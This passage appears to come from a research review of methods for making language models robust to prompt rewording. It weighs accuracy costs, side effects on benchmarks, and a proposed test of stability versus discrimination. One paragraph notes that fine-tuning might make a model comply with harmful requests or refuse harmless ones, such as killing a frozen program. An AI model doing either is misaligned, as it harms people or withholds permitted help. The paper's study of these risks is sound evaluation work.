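Zhou and colleagues print the three text results twice but match them to different models each time. The losing combination of −12.9 and +5.7 belongs to Llama in the main text and to Olmo in the appendix. The appendix is almost certainly right, because it lists a recovery of 75.5% for Llama, which fits a gain of 12.6 points after a loss of 16.7. In the main text's version, Qwen would gain 12.6 points after losing only 6.1.

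Whether the correction raises overall accuracy depends heavily on $p$, the share of prompts that are altered. By the same calculation, it does so in 11 of the 35 combinations of model, task and type of change when $p$ is a tenth, in 15 when it is a fifth, and in 24 when it is a half. Nine more combinations need an even larger share, and in the remaining two the correction lowers accuracy on both altered and clean prompts. Most of the combinations that gain at low $p$ have no measured loss on clean prompts.

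This is less favourable than the positive "combined" scores that the paper reports for most tasks. Working backwards from those scores suggests that they count roughly 50 to 70 altered prompts for every clean one, a mix that few services receive. The ratio is probably this high because each test question has one original and dozens of altered versions.

The break-even shares are also rough, because each test used 70 questions. If the correction changes whether 5% of the clean answers are right, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

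$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{70}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

Llama's measured loss of 1.9 points on clean prompts is therefore consistent with a true loss of either zero or 7 points. A 7-point loss would raise its break-even share from 10% to 30%. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 2,000 labelled questions, which is more than some forms of fine-tuning need.

When one company writes all the prompts, $p$ is close to zero, and the sensible remedy is to pick a prompt format that works. A public chat service has a higher $p$, but many of its altered prompts are paraphrases, and nobody has yet measured $g$ for paraphrases.

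### Accuracy and general ability after training

Training methods do not switch between clean and altered prompts, so their accuracy losses appear elsewhere. On Llama3.2-1B, for instance, gradient merging scored two to four points lower than shuffled training on new tasks.

Chain of Guidance made models more consistent but didn't always improve their answers. Raj and colleagues compared the models' answers with reference answers using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. With full fine-tuning, adding Chain of Guidance lowered this score in all four comparisons, for instance from 0.680 to 0.643 for Llama 2 on the large set. With LoRA, it raised the score in three of four. BERTScore is a crude substitute for accuracy, but people also labelled the answers of the LoRA versions of Llama 2, judging 49.9% correct before training, 52.3% after plain LoRA and 53.1% after LoRA with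 Chain of Guidance.

The same study has the most direct evidence on general ability. Raj and colleagues tested the original and fine-tuned models on public benchmarks. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose, as expected after training on questions from it. Scores on HellaSwag and Winogrande fell little or not at all. The only significant loss was on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA, and the larger training set tended to do more damage than the smaller one. The researchers describe the models fully fine-tuned with Chain of Guidance on the large set as "unusable in a number of other tasks".

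Short training targets may explain the loss in mathematics. A model solves GSM-8K problems by writing out the steps, and training on thousands of one- or two-word answers could make it less likely to do so. Raj and colleagues also trained versions on long answers, but these versions were less consistent (0.253 against 0.305 on the large set). Testing them on GSM-8K would show whether longer targets preserve mathematical ability. The result would matter for other methods too, because most training sets for prompt robustness consist of short answers.

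Fine-tuning could also damage a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. Sadrieh, and separately Zhou and colleagues, started from base models, which have had little training in refusing such requests, so their experiments can't show whether that training survives. Raj and colleagues used chat models, but the benchmark results they discuss don't cover refusals.

After fine-tuning, a model might start to comply with harmful requests because the training data never contained a refusal. It might also refuse a harmless question about how to "kill" a frozen program because it has learned to treat similar prompts alike. Measuring refusals only on harmful requests would miss the second error.

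### Changes that should alter the answer

A robust model ignores changes of wording but still responds to changes of meaning, even though a change of meaning can involve far fewer words. "Which of these drugs is safe in pregnancy?" and "What can a pregnant woman take from this list?" share hardly any words but have the same answer. Adding "not" before "safe" in the first question reverses the answer. A model trained only on typos and format changes might learn that small edits never matter, which would be dangerous for questions like these.

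The main evaluations of PAFT, Chain of Guidance, LAP, debiasing and gradient merging vary a prompt in ways that should leave the answer unchanged. They don't include a matching set of edits that should change the answer, so it is unknown how much these methods make a model less sensitive to changes that matter. The way each method trains gives some idea of the risk.

Training on many wordings gives some protection, because different questions keep different target answers. Winogrande illustrates this well, since its questions were written in pairs that differ by a word or so, and the difference flips the answer. A model that ignored the changed word would get exactly one question right in each pair and score 50%. PAFT's model scored 82%. If every test question still had its partner, the model must have got both right in at least 64% of pairs:

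$$\text{both right} - \text{both wrong} = 2 \times 0.82 - 1 = 0.64$$

This protection covers the question but not the instruction around it. All PAFT prompts for a task mean the same thing, so the model can reach a low loss by recognising the type of question and ignoring the instruction. If it is told to choose the *wrong* option, it might still choose the right one. Sun and colleagues found that a familiar instruction for the wrong task can produce better results than a new one for the right task, which gives some reason for concern.

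Of these methods, only CoIN adds a loss that separates prompts needing different answers. But the instruction never changes in its negative examples, so they don't teach a model to notice a new constraint in the instruction either.

LAP can exclude a change in meaning from training only if the model already responds to that change. When the added loss is limited to 0.05, the probability of a one-token answer can fall from 0.90 to no lower than about 0.86. If the model handles a negation correctly, the corresponding shift would exceed this limit, so LAP wouldn't train on it. The shift is allowed if the model ignores the negation, and training could then reinforce the mistake. This is a risk only in principle, because the shifts that Fu and Barez report seem too small to represent such edits.

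Raj and colleagues came closest to addressing the problem of near-identical questions with different answers. Their large training set included 1,200 such questions from AmbigQA. After LoRA training with Chain of Guidance, Llama 2's BERTScore on the large set's test questions rose from 0.560 to 0.610. These scores pool four datasets, so we can't tell from them whether the model got better or worse at telling such questions apart.

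A suitable test would pair each prompt with a paraphrase and with a small edit that changes the right answer, such as a negation, a different number or an added condition. Two scores are necessary:

$$\text{stability} = \text{share of items with the original and the paraphrase both right}$$

$$\text{discrimination} = \text{share of items with the original and the edited prompt both right}$$

A model that always ignores the edit can have perfect stability but has zero discrimination. The comparison should include a copy of the model trained for as long on the original wording alone, since any fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks could reduce attention to instructions. If 10% of 1,000 items changed between right and wrong, the standard error of a change in either score would be about one percentage point, which is small enough to detect a three-point loss.

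Researchers could answer most of the open questions about cost using the same trained models. They would need to record the GPU-hours for each method, including tuning runs and data generation, and the number of tokens each model writes per answer. They could measure side effects with mathematics problems and paired refusal tests. They would have to measure the share of altered prompts in real use. If they checked a random sample of 1,000 prompts from a service and found that 10% were altered, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, which is small enough to decide whether to use a correction for most of the tasks that Zhou and colleagues tested.
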